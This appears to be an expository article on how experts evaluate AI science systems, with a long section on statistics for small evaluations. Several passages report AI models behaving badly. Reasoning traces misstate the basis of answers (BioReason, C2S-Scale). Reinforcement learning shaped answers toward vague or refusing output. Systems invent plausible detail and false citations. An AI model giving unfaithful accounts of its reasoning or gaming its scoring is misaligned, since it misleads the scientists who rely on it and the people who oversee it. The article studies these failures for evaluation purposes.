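An expert who checked only the numbers in the Kosmos report on mouse brains would have missed an unsupported conclusion. Nine of the 15 chemicals that Kosmos ranked as most changed by cooling were also in the top 15 of the original human analysis, and the sizes of the changes were almost identical. Kosmos then looked for a correlation between the building blocks of DNA and RNA and the raw materials from which cells make them. It found no strong correlation and concluded that the cells were not making the building blocks from scratch, but measurements taken at single moments cannot show that on their own.

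### Reasoning that reads well

In some reviews, experts judge the quality of the reasoning but not whether each step is true. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a model that FutureHouse trained to design molecules and predict reactions. The model writes a reasoning trace before it answers.

Five chemists and chemical engineers, four with PhDs and one PhD candidate, each assessed 15 traces. They rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"):

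- genuineness: the trace contains no contrived or performative reasoning
- faithfulness: the model reached its answer from the trace alone, without sudden leaps
- exploration: the trace shows non-linear reasoning, self-reflection or backtracking

Narayanan and colleagues chart the ratings and summarize them in one sentence, describing the reasoning as "generally coherent" and as proceeding logically from question to answer. They report no average scores in the text and no measure of how far the five reviewers agreed.

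A trace could receive top ratings on all three statements and still be wrong. It might start with a false claim about a reaction, include an alternative, return to the first idea and follow it consistently to a molecule that does not work. A short, correct derivation would score poorly on exploration because it needed no backtracking. The ratings describe how an argument proceeds, and they reflect its accuracy only if the reviewer happens to lower them for a factual mistake.

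ether0's training is another reason for caution. FutureHouse trained it largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The reward depended on the format and the final answer, not on the reasoning. As training went on, accuracy rose, but the traces began to contain invented chemicals, stray foreign characters and irrelevant thoughts. To remove these, the developers had a language model grade the traces and discarded the bad ones before the next stage of training. They instructed the grader to look at typos, formatting and relevance, and not to analyse the accuracy of scientific claims. Some of the coherence the chemists saw may therefore come from selecting text that reads well.

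The team trained a second version of the model without reasoning traces, and it did worse on most types of problem. But on some, such as changing a molecule to make it more soluble, writing out the reasoning brought no clear benefit. A chemist who reviews a trace on one of those tasks may be studying text that contributed little to the answer.

### When the written reasoning is not the basis of the answer

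The main objection to step-by-step review is that the text experts examine may have little to do with how the model arrived at its answer. In the ether0 rubric, "faithful" means that the answer follows from the visible text. Readers can judge this, but they cannot determine by reading whether the text caused the answer.

Finding out whether a model uses its biological inputs takes an experiment on the model. In *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments on six specialised models by changing one part of the input at a time.

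One of the six, BioReason, predicts which disease a genetic change causes. Its input is a numerical representation of the DNA and text that names the gene and describes related biological pathways. Its reasoning traces start with the DNA letter that changed and then give the steps linking the gene to the disease.

The DNA made almost no difference to BioReason's accuracy, which was 84.7% with both the real sequence and a shuffled one, although 7% of individual answers changed. Removing the gene's name reduced accuracy the most. When the team combined the DNA from one case with the text from another, the prediction matched the text 97.9% of the time.

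Nothing in the traces showed this. In all 145 test cases, the version of BioReason trained by reinforcement learning wrote that a T had changed to a C, and it wrote the same thing when the DNA was shuffled. In 111 of the cases, one letter had been substituted for another, and the stated change was correct in only 7.2% of those (about 8).

If reviewers marked only the first error, they would stop at this opening step in nearly every trace and miss the part about the gene, which is closer to what determined the answer. A reviewer who didn't have the DNA sequence would see a precise, technical statement and have no reason to doubt it.

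Fang and colleagues then tried to repair the step by training BioReason to output the changed letters correctly, which it did in 67.1% of the test cases. Shuffling the DNA now cut that figure to 12.2%, so this part of the output did depend on the sequence. But shuffling lowered the accuracy of the disease predictions by only about 2 percentage points, so the predictions still did not depend on the improved step. The improvement also largely disappeared on DNA that the model had not seen in training.

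BioReason-Pro, a related model for proteins, had a more visible problem, because its final answer sometimes didn't match its reasoning trace. The model receives a list of the protein's known features, predictions of its function from another program, and a representation of its sequence. In 53 cases, Fang and colleagues replaced the list of features with one from a different protein, which pointed to a function that the first protein was not known to have. In 23 of these, the trace described that function in the model's own words, but the final answer followed the other program's predictions. For example, one trace described a part of the protein that recognises DNA, but the model's list of functions did not include binding DNA. An expert could catch this by comparing the trace with the answer, without knowing how the model works.

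The third model, C2S-Scale, identifies a cell's type from a list of its most active genes. It does not write a trace, so the team asked it to explain its answers. It typically named about 65 genes, most of them for parts of the ribosome, which makes proteins in every cell. Such genes are little help in identifying a cell's type. The predictions, however, depended heavily on the genes that distinguish one cell type from another. Removing those genes from the list lowered accuracy from 44.6% to 12.7%, while removing the same number of similarly active ordinary genes did not change it.

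The first few genes in each explanation were more informative than the rest. But when C2S-Scale named the wrong type of cell, those genes tended to be markers of that wrong type, which would make the mistake look well supported. Asking for an explanation also lowered accuracy from 45% to 41%, so asking a model to explain its answer can change the answer.

The six models are specialised systems that combine language models with biological data, so a general model such as GPT-5 Pro may behave differently. Three of the other inputs that the team tested, in ChatNT, Prot2Text-V2 and CellWhisperer, also did contribute to the models' answers. But the findings show that a detailed, relevant-looking trace is not necessarily a record of how the model reached its answer.

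### What a check of the steps can still establish

How a model produced a claim or an inference does not affect whether the claim is true or the inference valid. IL-2 suppresses the development of Th17 cells whether GPT-5 Pro derived that fact, reproduced it from a paper or added it afterwards to justify a guess. A laboratory assessing a single proposal therefore has less reason to worry that the written reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. Step-by-step review can still show which claims already have evidence, where the argument fails and which claim an experiment should test, such as the IL-2 link in the T cell case.

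In mathematics, a reader can check a proof without knowing whether the model's traces accurately record how the model found it. Bubeck needed the traces to be accurate because he was reading them to make sure that a model had not found a proof on the web.

Step-by-step review is much weaker evidence about whether to trust the model's next answer. BioReason relies on the gene's name, which works well unless the same text can match more than one disease, as it could in 165 of the 1,449 test questions. Reviewers who gave the steps good marks in the easy cases would not learn from those marks that the hard cases are a problem.

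To find out what an answer depends on, evaluators need to run the model again with different evidence, as Fang and colleagues did. Experts can help by predicting how the answer should change. If evaluators altered Unutmaz's data so that low glucose alone raised Th17 cells as much as 2-DG did, an answer that depended on the weak effect of low glucose in the original data should move towards explaining the result by a simple energy shortage. If GPT-5 Pro still put glycosylation first, with the same confidence, its stated reason was probably not what had led it to that answer.

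## Judging whether an answer is specific

An answer with little content can do well in a step-by-step review, so some evaluations, such as ALDbench, score specificity separately.

### Why vague answers are hard to fault

In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), annotators decided which claims about scientific concepts were worth checking. Two annotators accepted the claim that micropores are less than 2 nanometres in size and rejected "Engineered materials with specific properties can meet the demands of targeted applications" as too vague. A measurement could contradict the first claim, but probably not the second.

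Suppose that a new blood pressure drug slows the healing of wounds, and researchers ask two models why. In this invented example, the models answer:

- **Answer A:** The drug may affect signalling in skin cells, which could change how wounds heal.
- **Answer B:** The drug makes fibroblasts release less collagen, but only when the growth factor TGF-beta is present.

Fibroblasts are the cells that make connective tissue, and collagen is the protein that gives it strength. Each detail in answer B adds a way to refute it.

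| Detail in answer B | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Cell type: fibroblasts | Fibroblasts release as much collagen as before, and a different kind of skin cell changes |
| Direction: less collagen | Fibroblasts release more collagen |
| Condition: only with TGF-beta | Collagen falls just as much without TGF-beta |

None of these results would refute answer A. Because of the word "may", even finding no effect on skin cells would not clearly contradict it. A reviewer who is 90% sure of each of the three details in answer B, and treats them as independent, should be only 73% sure of the whole answer (0.9³), but could be almost certain of answer A. Scoring answers by how likely they are to be true therefore favours answer A, although only answer B gives a laboratory a cell type to grow and something to measure.

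Training can push models in the same direction. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded two small models for long answers in which every claim had support. An answer lost the whole accuracy reward for a single unsupported claim, but at most 0.2 points for being thin. On a test of long factual answers, one of the models, Qwen3-4B, went from giving answers with no false claims 38% of the time to 73%, but its average number of claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 14.7. Although the share of claims that were correct rose from 89.9% to 97.3%, the number of correct claims per answer fell from about 20 to 14. The scoring also counted a refusal to answer as correct, since it contained no claims.

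A human panel applies a similar rule when it records only whether an answer contains an error. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), specialists in life-cycle assessment, the study of a product's total environmental impact, found incorrect or misleading information in 37.2% of answers. The paper notes that one error was enough to put an otherwise good answer in this group.

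Leaving out the conditions does not always make a claim safer. "The drug reduces collagen" is less specific than answer B, but it could imply that the effect occurs in every tissue and at every dose. *Generics in science communication* (2026) warns that such general statements can hide variation between people and contexts, even when the finding is robust.

### Ways of scoring specificity

The simplest method is to ask reviewers why they marked an answer down. In *What Don't You Understand?* (2026), university teachers rated a model's descriptions of the misconceptions behind students' wrong answers. If they rated a description below "Excellent", they could cite accuracy, relevance, clarity or specificity as the reason. In immunology, 3 of the 28 descriptions were rated below "Excellent", all for lack of specificity, which the overall ratings alone would not have shown.

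A more detailed method checks each kind of detail separately. *SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to advice about natural hazards, such as how to protect a city's power lines from a hurricane. Language models checked each claim for four details: the hazard, location, time frame and intensity. They marked a detail "n/a" if the claim did not mention it. Otherwise, they marked it "yes" if the source documents supported it and "no" if they did not. The score is a weighted average, with weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

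The average leaves out details marked "n/a", so an answer loses nothing by omitting them. The effect is clear for two answers of one claim each:

| Answer | Score if missing details are left out | Score if missing details count as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only the hazard, with support | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Gives all four details, but the intensity lacks support | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The more general answer wins under the published rule. The score therefore measures how reliable an answer's details are, and it can fail to reflect that the answer gives hardly any details.

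Another test from Shomee and colleagues addresses this problem better. They change the hazard or location in the question and measure how much the answer changes. If advice about hurricanes in Miami would work equally well for wildfires in San Diego, it is not specific to either.

A model rewarded for the number of details it gives can add true statements that do not help to answer the question. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for accuracy and for the number of supported facts. Both increased, but the new answers won only 36.9% of comparisons with the original model's answers, partly because they contained more general facts of little relevance. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and relevance instead, the new answers won 54.4%. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that, for every method that produced long answers, about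 two fifths of those answers contained true but irrelevant claims. Counting details is therefore useful only if someone also checks their relevance.

### Ten lines of evidence for a quantum critical point

Another way to measure specificity is to list the findings that a good answer should contain. In the cuprate study, the panel listed ten for the question about evidence for a quantum critical point, including a peak in the specific heat at low temperature, a large thermopower (the voltage that a temperature difference produces), and kinks in ultrasound measurements.

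Coverage is the share of the list that an answer includes. An answer that mentioned only "unusual behaviour in several experiments" would score zero, however true it was. Guo and colleagues report that even the best systems covered only a small subset of the ten. NotebookLM, for example, ended its answer with four points:

| NotebookLM's point | On the experts' list? |
|---|---|
| Electrical resistance rises in a straight line with temperature | Yes |
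| The specific heat has a peak | Yes |
| The Hall coefficient, which reflects the number of charge carriers, changes | Partly, as the list has two more precise findings of this kind |
| Electrons scatter at the "Planckian" rate, a proposed quantum limit | No |

A strict grader would give these points 2 out of 10. A generous grader could count the Hall coefficient as covering both related findings and give 4, so how a grader reads one sentence can double the score. Guo and colleagues do not report coverage percentages.

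The prompt also asked for a concise answer, so a low score may partly reflect brevity. A system that could have reported all ten findings might still have left some out.

The Planckian point adds nothing to coverage, although some specialists might accept it as evidence. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to combine coverage with precision, the share of an answer's content that is both correct and necessary. A grader judges precision separately from the list, so padding lowers it but a valid extra point does not. The extra point still adds nothing to coverage, so a model that gives good evidence from outside the list can score below one that repeats what the experts expected.

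### Evidence from the right kind of cell

A mechanism can be well established and still not apply to the cells in the question. *PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict how a drug or genetic change affects the activity of a particular gene. In one example, a compound called IN1451 lowers the activity of the gene LZIC in two types of immune cell, T cells and myeloid cells, but not in a third, natural killer cells. An explanation that ignored the cell type could not be right for all three. The small model Qwen3-4B predicted an increase in every case, and its explanation each time was that the compound removed something that suppressed the gene.

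Each question has a reference mechanism, a chain of steps from the drug or genetic change to the affected gene. Software assembled these chains from databases of known interactions and kept only those that agreed with the experimental result. A chain can agree with the result even if some of its steps do not happen in the cells concerned, so a biology expert checked 160 chains against the literature.

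| Expert's finding | Share of the 160 mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Whole mechanism supported | 58.1% |
| Whole mechanism uncertain | 38.8% |
| Whole mechanism unsupported | 3.1% |
| Evidence for at least one of the two critical steps | 91.2% |
| Evidence for both critical steps | 51.9% |
| Evidence for every required step | 26.2% |
| Evidence from the exact cell type or context | 26.9% |

The critical steps are those nearest the start and end of the chain. Of the 160 mechanisms, the expert called 93 supported but found evidence from the exact context for only 43. At least 50 of the "supported" mechanisms therefore rest on evidence from other cells or conditions. This may be reasonable, since many interactions occur in several types of cell, but the LZIC example shows the risk. Evidence from the exact context was especially rare for genetic changes (12.5%, compared with 41.2% for drugs).

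The figure for every required step may be too low, because the expert checked all the steps in only 100 of the chains. The audit also used only one expert, so it doesn't measure how often a second biologist would have agreed.

Because of these gaps, a model could lose marks for departing from a reference mechanism that nobody has demonstrated in the relevant cells. PertReason gives credit for reproducing the steps in the reference, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a valid alternative route may score lower.

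### Coherent explanations with little support

Kim and colleagues also report 960 judgements of explanations for 160 questions. Each question had explanations from five models and one deliberately corrupted control. The paper attributes the judgements to "rule-based evaluators", not to the expert who checked the reference mechanisms, although it calls the exercise a "source-blinded biological audit", which sounds like the work of biologists.

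The evaluators did not know where each explanation came from. Their criteria included whether its steps formed a coherent path and whether biological evidence supported it. The table leaves out one of the two versions of the team's own model, which scored almost the same as the other.

| Source of explanation | Coherent path | Overall biological support |
|---|---|---|
| PertReasonLM (the team's model) | 0.569 | 0.869 |
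| GPT-5.4 | 0.541 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.578 | 0.569 |
| SUMMER (a system that retrieves information first) | 0.631 | 0.466 |
| Corrupted controls | 1.000 | 0.047 |

The corrupted controls had perfect scores for coherence and near-zero scores for support. A chain can name particular genes and connect every step while getting the interactions wrong, so a high coherence score is no substitute for checking the steps. Because the scores came from rules, they do not show whether a biologist would have noticed the corruption.

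Broad biological similarity to the reference was also a poor guide to whether evidence supported an explanation. Kim and colleagues measured whether the genes in an explanation take part in the same broad processes as those in the reference. This similarity had a weak negative correlation with biological support (−0.18). The relationship became slightly positive after controlling for the explanation's source and length, so the negative result may come from differences between the sources.

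### Familiar biology in place of the data

An explanation can also be full of technical detail that has little to do with the data. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models raw measurements from individual cells and asked for scientific conclusions. The best of the 17 combinations of model and supporting software passed 16 of its 63 attempts (25.4%).

In one group of tasks, the models had to find the T cells that reacted most strongly to a melanoma. Many models chose cells with high levels of CD39 or PD-1, two proteins that biologists associate with T cells that have been fighting a tumour. A model could have given that answer without opening the dataset. The tasks called for evidence from this experiment about which T cells were physically attached to other cells, such as tumour cells, and which had multiplied into large groups with the same receptor.

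The researchers tested this habit by swapping the labels for single cells and attached cells while leaving the measurements unchanged. Many models either changed the result back to what biologists would normally expect, or followed the data partway and then overgeneralised. Reviewers who see only the final answer could easily miss this, because they would expect the familiar explanation too.

Another task compared tumour cells attached to T cells with tumour cells on their own. Certain groups of genes were more active in the attached cells, and the models often interpreted this as evidence of a particular mechanism. But the researchers had collected the cells after they attached, so the data could not show whether the gene activity came before the contact or resulted from it. A more specific answer was therefore worse. Every model failed this task.

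In a third task, no type of signal between human and monkey cells in an embryo clearly dominated, but models often described the most common type as dominant. Only 2 of 50 attempts passed.

Some of the answers marked as failures may have been valid. Software compared each conclusion with a fixed set of acceptable ones, and Diks and colleagues acknowledge that this method penalises some valid claims they had not anticipated.

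### Predictions that distinguish one mechanism from another

One sign of a specific mechanism is that it leads to different predictions from its rivals. Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scored this directly. Models had five simulated experiments to work out which of 20 mechanisms governed a chemical reaction with a catalyst. The scale for their predictions runs from 0 to 2:

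| Score | What the model predicts |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing concrete about how the candidate mechanisms would respond |
| 1 | Something vague, such as "should increase rate", or a difference only between broad families of mechanisms |
| 2 | Different results for particular mechanisms, tied to individual reaction steps or to something observable, such as an early slowdown |

Two attempts at the same problem identified the same possible mechanisms, including one in which the catalyst needs an extra molecule of the starting material. The better attempt proposed running the reaction with very little starting material. It predicted that the reaction would slow or stall under that mechanism but continue if the catalyst only needed activating. The weaker attempt proposed adding some of the product and predicted that this might affect one mechanism and not another, without describing an observable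 result. The first prediction scored 2 and the second 1.

In the T cell case, an answer would earn 2 points for predicting that extra IL-2 reverses the rise in Th17 cells if a weak IL-2 signal causes the rise, but has little effect if 2-DG merely slows the growth of other T cells. An answer predicting that IL-2 "should affect the cells" would earn 1 point at most.

The scale does not require the predictions to be true. Two language models gave the scores, and two researchers with chemistry expertise checked a sample of 60. Across the ten models tested, those with higher prediction scores tended to identify the right mechanism more often (a correlation of 0.74). But when Kuroki and colleagues instructed nine of the models to reason through the necessary steps, prediction scores rose for all nine, while the changes in accuracy ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points and were all small enough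 to be due to chance. A model can therefore write more specific predictions without getting better at identifying the mechanism.

### When the detail is invented

Reviewers who value specificity may mistake invented detail for expertise. NotebookLM's false statement about neutron scattering named a particular cuprate, two measurement techniques and a result, which are the kinds of detail a specificity scale rewards. The answer also listed 27 references, two of them about materials that are not cuprates. The specialists caught these errors, but Guo and colleagues warn that the systems' authoritative tone could mislead non-experts. The ChemExplain results suggest that even experts could also be misled on questions outside their own specialism.

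Automated scorers can also mistake detail for correctness. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), one scorer ranked a long, wrong mathematical answer with detailed steps in the 99.8th percentile. Human experts may be more careful, but the scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study seldom checked citations, so they could easily have missed an invented reference.

Whether a model benefits from guessing depends partly on how the rubric scores missing and wrong details. If both score zero, a model loses nothing by inventing a cell type or a concentration, and it gains a point whenever the guess is right. If a correct detail earns 1 point, a missing one earns 0 and a wrong one loses 1, a guess gains points on average only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If a wrong detail loses 3 points, the threshold rises to 75%.

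Wang and colleagues used a much weaker deterrent for short questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and a refusal 0.1, so guessing scored better on average than refusing whenever the chance of being right was above 10%. A laboratory that would spend months testing a wrong detail would want a far higher threshold. But reviewers can penalise only the errors they recognise, and they often cannot tell whether an untested mechanism is wrong. They can still mark a detail as unsupported, as the expert in the PertReason audit did by calling many mechanisms uncertain.

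## What a small number of questions can show

Expert time is scarce, so many of these studies use only a few dozen questions. With so few, chance can produce differences that look like findings. One example is an expert study of Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several AI agents generate, criticise and refine research hypotheses for a goal that a scientist supplies.

### Co-Scientist's average rank

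Google's developers described Co-Scientist in a preprint in 2025, and a paper on it appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, according to Nature Asia (2026). Besides laboratory tests of some proposals, the preprint reports a comparison of four AI systems on 11 research goals. The experts who had set the goals ranked the systems' outputs from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist's outputs had an average rank of 2.36 and average scores of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 out of 5 for impact.

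An expert who ranked the four outputs at random would give each system an average rank of 2.5. A single random rank has a standard deviation of 1.12, so an average over 11 goals has a standard error of 1.12 / √11, or about 0.34. Standard error measures how much an average would typically vary if someone repeated the study with new goals. Co-Scientist's average rank was 0.14 better than random, or about 0.4 standard errors. Researchers usually look for a difference of about two standard errors, which here would require an average rank of about 1.8.

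Co-Scientist's lead is also small when measured by total rank. Its average rank of 2.36 over 11 goals means its ranks added up to 26, compared with an expected total of 27.5 for random ranking. If one expert had ranked it third instead of first, its total would have been 28, which is worse than random.

If the experts gave no ties, the ranks for each goal add up to 10, so the other three systems must have averaged about 2.55, close to the top system's 2.36. If all four had been equally good, chance alone would have given the top one an average of 2.36 or better about 98% of the time.

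Co-Scientist may still have been better than the others, but eleven goals are too few to tell. If its true average rank were 2.36, a study would need about 260 goals for a lead of that size to reach two standard errors. Its developers also caution that the evaluation was small.

The novelty and impact averages are uncertain too. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, which would not be unusual on a five-point scale, the 95% intervals would be about 3.0 to 4.3 for novelty and 2.4 to 3.8 for impact. The method for calculating these intervals captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies.

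### Counting wins on the same questions

When two systems answer the same questions, the simplest analysis is to count how often each one gives the better answer. The sign test gives the probability that equally good systems would produce a count at least as lopsided as the one observed. If one system wins nine of 11 questions and there are no ties, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible sequences of wins and losses. Each system wins at least nine times in 67 of them, so the p-value is (67 + 67) / 2,048, or about 0.065.

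| Wins out of 11 | p-value |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.012 |
| 11 | 0.001 |

For a difference to be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, one system has to win at least 10 of the 11 comparisons. A system that gives the better answer 80% of the time will win that many in only about 32% of such studies, and one that gives the better answer 90% of the time will do so in about 70%. A result of "no significant difference" from 11 questions is therefore weak evidence that two systems are equally good.

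Detecting smaller differences between systems takes many more questions. A study needs about 50 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that one system is better than another if it wins 70% of the time. It needs about 1,200 if the better system wins 54% of the time, the rate implied by o3's lead over its close rival on SciArena.

Using the same questions for both systems makes the comparison more precise, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the gain. If two models' scores on individual questions vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference, so an unpaired comparison would need twice as many questions for the same precision. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction in variance at a third, but its numbers give a half.)

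Total scores alone do not allow a paired analysis. Suppose model A answers 16 of 20 questions correctly and model B answers 10. If A was right on every question that B got right, A won six comparisons and lost none, and the sign test gives p = 0.03. If A alone was right on eight questions and B alone on two, the totals are the same but p = 0.11. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the study publishes results for each question. Similarly, Co-Scientist's average rank is not enough for a sign test because it does not show how often Co-Scientist beat any particular rival.

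### Intervals for small counts

Many evaluations report a percentage, such as the share of answers that experts accepted. The textbook 95% interval for a share *p* observed in *n* answers is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If experts accept 18 of 20 answers, this interval runs from 77% to 103%, although a share cannot exceed 100%. If they accept all 20, the interval has no width, which implies that experts would accept every answer the model gives.

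Both faults have the same cause. The textbook method estimates the uncertainty from the observed share, which may itself be far from the true one. The Wilson interval instead includes every true rate that would make the observed share unsurprising, using the uncertainty that would apply at that rate. Its formula is:

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

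For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. The centre of the Wilson interval is closer to 50% than the observed share is, and the shift is larger when *n* is small. For 18 out of 20 (90%), the interval runs from 70% to 97%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested several methods of calculating an interval for a model's accuracy, using simulated evaluations in which they knew the true value. They generated 80,000 sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and checked how often each interval contained that value. With 100 questions, the textbook "95%" interval, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also did badly on small sets.

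The Wilson interval performed well, and so did a Bayesian method that starts by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one. A few months earlier, Miller had recommended the textbook formula and considered the bootstrap unnecessary in most cases, but his argument assumes a large number of questions. The two papers agree about tests with thousands of questions. Expert studies are usually much smaller, so Bowyer and colleagues' advice is more relevant to them.

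The published percentages for the Kosmos reports imply that scientists marked 81 of 102 statements as supported. Mitchener and colleagues let them answer "unsure" at first, then clarified poorly worded statements and asked for a definite verdict. Treating each verdict as independent gives these Wilson intervals:

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
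| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The interval for interpretations is wide, so the share Kosmos gets right could be anywhere from less than half to about three quarters. But its lower accuracy on interpretations than on data analysis is probably not just due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.02. The study therefore provides stronger evidence for this difference than for any particular accuracy on interpretations.

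### When experts find no errors

Suppose experts read 20 answers and find no errors. If the true error rate were 14%, the chance of this result would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. The result therefore rules out error rates above about 14% at the 95% confidence level, but it does not rule out a rate of 10%.

The upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, which gives 15% for 20 answers. Showing that the error rate is below 1% therefore requires about 300 answers with no errors. These figures also assume that the reviewers notice every error. If they miss half of the errors, 20 answers in which they found none are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 28%.

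### Ratings that are not independent

These calculations treat each verdict as separate evidence. If three experts each rate 20 answers, the study has 60 ratings but only 20 answers. When one answer is poor, all three ratings of it tend to be low. Adding more experts makes the score for each answer more accurate, but it cannot show how the model would do on questions outside the study.

Survey statisticians measure the cost with the design effect:

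design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of ratings per answer, and *ρ* is the correlation between ratings of the same answer. Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 60 ratings in the example have a design effect of 2 and are equivalent to 30 independent ratings. Adding more experts could never raise that number above 40. The formula leaves out the dependence that can arise when a harsh reviewer lowers the scores of all 20 answers.

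Asking the model each question several times has a similar limit. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing evaluations, notes that two runs of the same model can differ in score by more than the reported gap between two models, because the wording of answers is partly random. Repeating the questions reduces this noise but not the effect of which questions the study happened to include. In an example by Miller, where questions range evenly from impossible to easy, two answers per question reduce the variance of the score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds.

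Questions can also depend on one another. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage. Miller found that the standard error of the score was 1.34 points when the calculation accounted for the shared passages and 0.44 when it did not, so ignoring them made the score look about three times as precise as it was.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on school mathematics problems. Each problem came from a template, which produces variants with different details. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded how much a small model's score varied from draw to draw. With 100 templates and one problem from each, the standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points. With 10 templates and 10 variants of each, it was 9.2. A model that could solve one variant could usually solve the others, so the correlation within a template was about 0.74.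 By the formula, 100 problems drawn from 10 templates give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

The claims in one Kosmos report share sources as well. A report contains three or four stories, each with about 25 claims based on eight or nine runs of the system's data analysis and literature search agents. One faulty analysis could therefore make several claims wrong. The 102 statements came from only three reports, or about 34 per report if the team took similar numbers from each. Even a small correlation within reports would widen the interval considerably.

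| Correlation within a report | Equivalent independent statements | 95% interval for the share supported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 102 | 71–86% |
| 0.04 | 44 | 65–89% |
| 0.10 | 24 | 60–91% |

These correlations are only illustrations, because nobody has published a measured value. For comparison, Qiu found a typical correlation of 0.037 between programming tasks from the same software project.

Three reports are also too few to estimate the correlation well. One common correction resamples whole groups, such as reports or projects, to see how much the score changes. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from two projects, the "95%" intervals from this method contained the right score only 53% of the time. When all 40 tasks came from one project, the intervals never contained it, because there was no second project to compare with. Qiu restored coverage to about 95% by estimating the correlation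 from earlier evaluations and widening the intervals to match. A new expert study could also use a correlation estimated from an earlier study, but only one with similar questions and reviewers.

### Which questions the result applies to

An interval describes the uncertainty that comes from drawing questions at random. Miller's formulas assume that the questions are a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population. Expert studies rarely sample questions at random. Their organisers choose the questions or the people who write them, and there is no list of all the questions in immunology or superconductivity to sample from.

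*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US standards agency NIST, separates "benchmark accuracy", a system's performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance across a wider population of similar questions, according to a summary by the trade news site ExecutiveGov. If a lab cares only about the 11 goals in the Co-Scientist study, it needs only benchmark accuracy, and the choice of goals adds no uncertainty. A lab with a different goal needs generalized accuracy, and how good that estimate is depends on how closely the tested goals resemble its own.

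Developers may pick questions that suit their system without meaning to, since they know what it does well. They may also pick unusually hard ones to show how much it can do. Either choice shifts the score, and adding more questions chosen the same way narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

Qiu's programming tasks give an idea of how large the shift can be even without any such preference. The full set had 500 tasks from 12 projects of very different sizes. Picking projects with equal probability, and then tasks within them, gave an average score 3 to 4 points lower than on all 500, because small projects counted for too much. When the design required 40 tasks from one project, only three projects were large enough, so tasks from the other nine could never be selected, and no reweighting can recover information about them. A "biology" question set with no ecology questions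 has the same problem.

Mitchener and colleagues call the three Kosmos reports they sampled "representative", but they also developed the system. They report that it could reach different discoveries when run again on the same problem. It also handled raw images and sequencing files poorly, and collaborators got the best results from clearly labelled, properly normalised data. The 79.4% figure may therefore be too high for a laboratory with messy data, and the interval around it does not account for this.

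A small set of questions gives a more stable score when it is spread across a field. In Qiu's study, 40 tasks from eight projects gave a slightly more stable score than 40 random tasks, while 40 tasks from two projects gave a score only about as stable as 26 random tasks would. Much of the difference between projects came from how hard their tasks were, so someone choosing 20 questions should vary the difficulty as well as the topic. The cuprate study, by contrast, asked all 67 of its questions about one field.

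### Finding failures and large differences

Small sets of questions are much better for showing that something can go wrong than for measuring how often it does. A single confirmed error disproves the claim that a system never makes that kind of error, however the organisers chose the question. The chance of seeing at least one error also rises quickly with the number of answers. If a model makes a certain mistake in 10% of its answers, 20 independent answers have an 88% chance of containing at least one example. That chance falls to 64% if the mistake occurs in 5% of answers and to 18% if it occurs in 1%, so finding rare failures requires a larger set or questions designed to provoke them.

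Close reading can also show how a system fails. The evaluators of Kosmos noticed that it tended to make claims that were too strong. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that its interpretations did badly because it confused statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They also found that it invented unusual measures that were often statistically sound but hard to interpret. A developer can act on any of these observations without knowing whether the overall accuracy is 71% or 86%. In the cuprate study, one answer showed that NotebookLM could attribute a false finding to papers that did not contain it.

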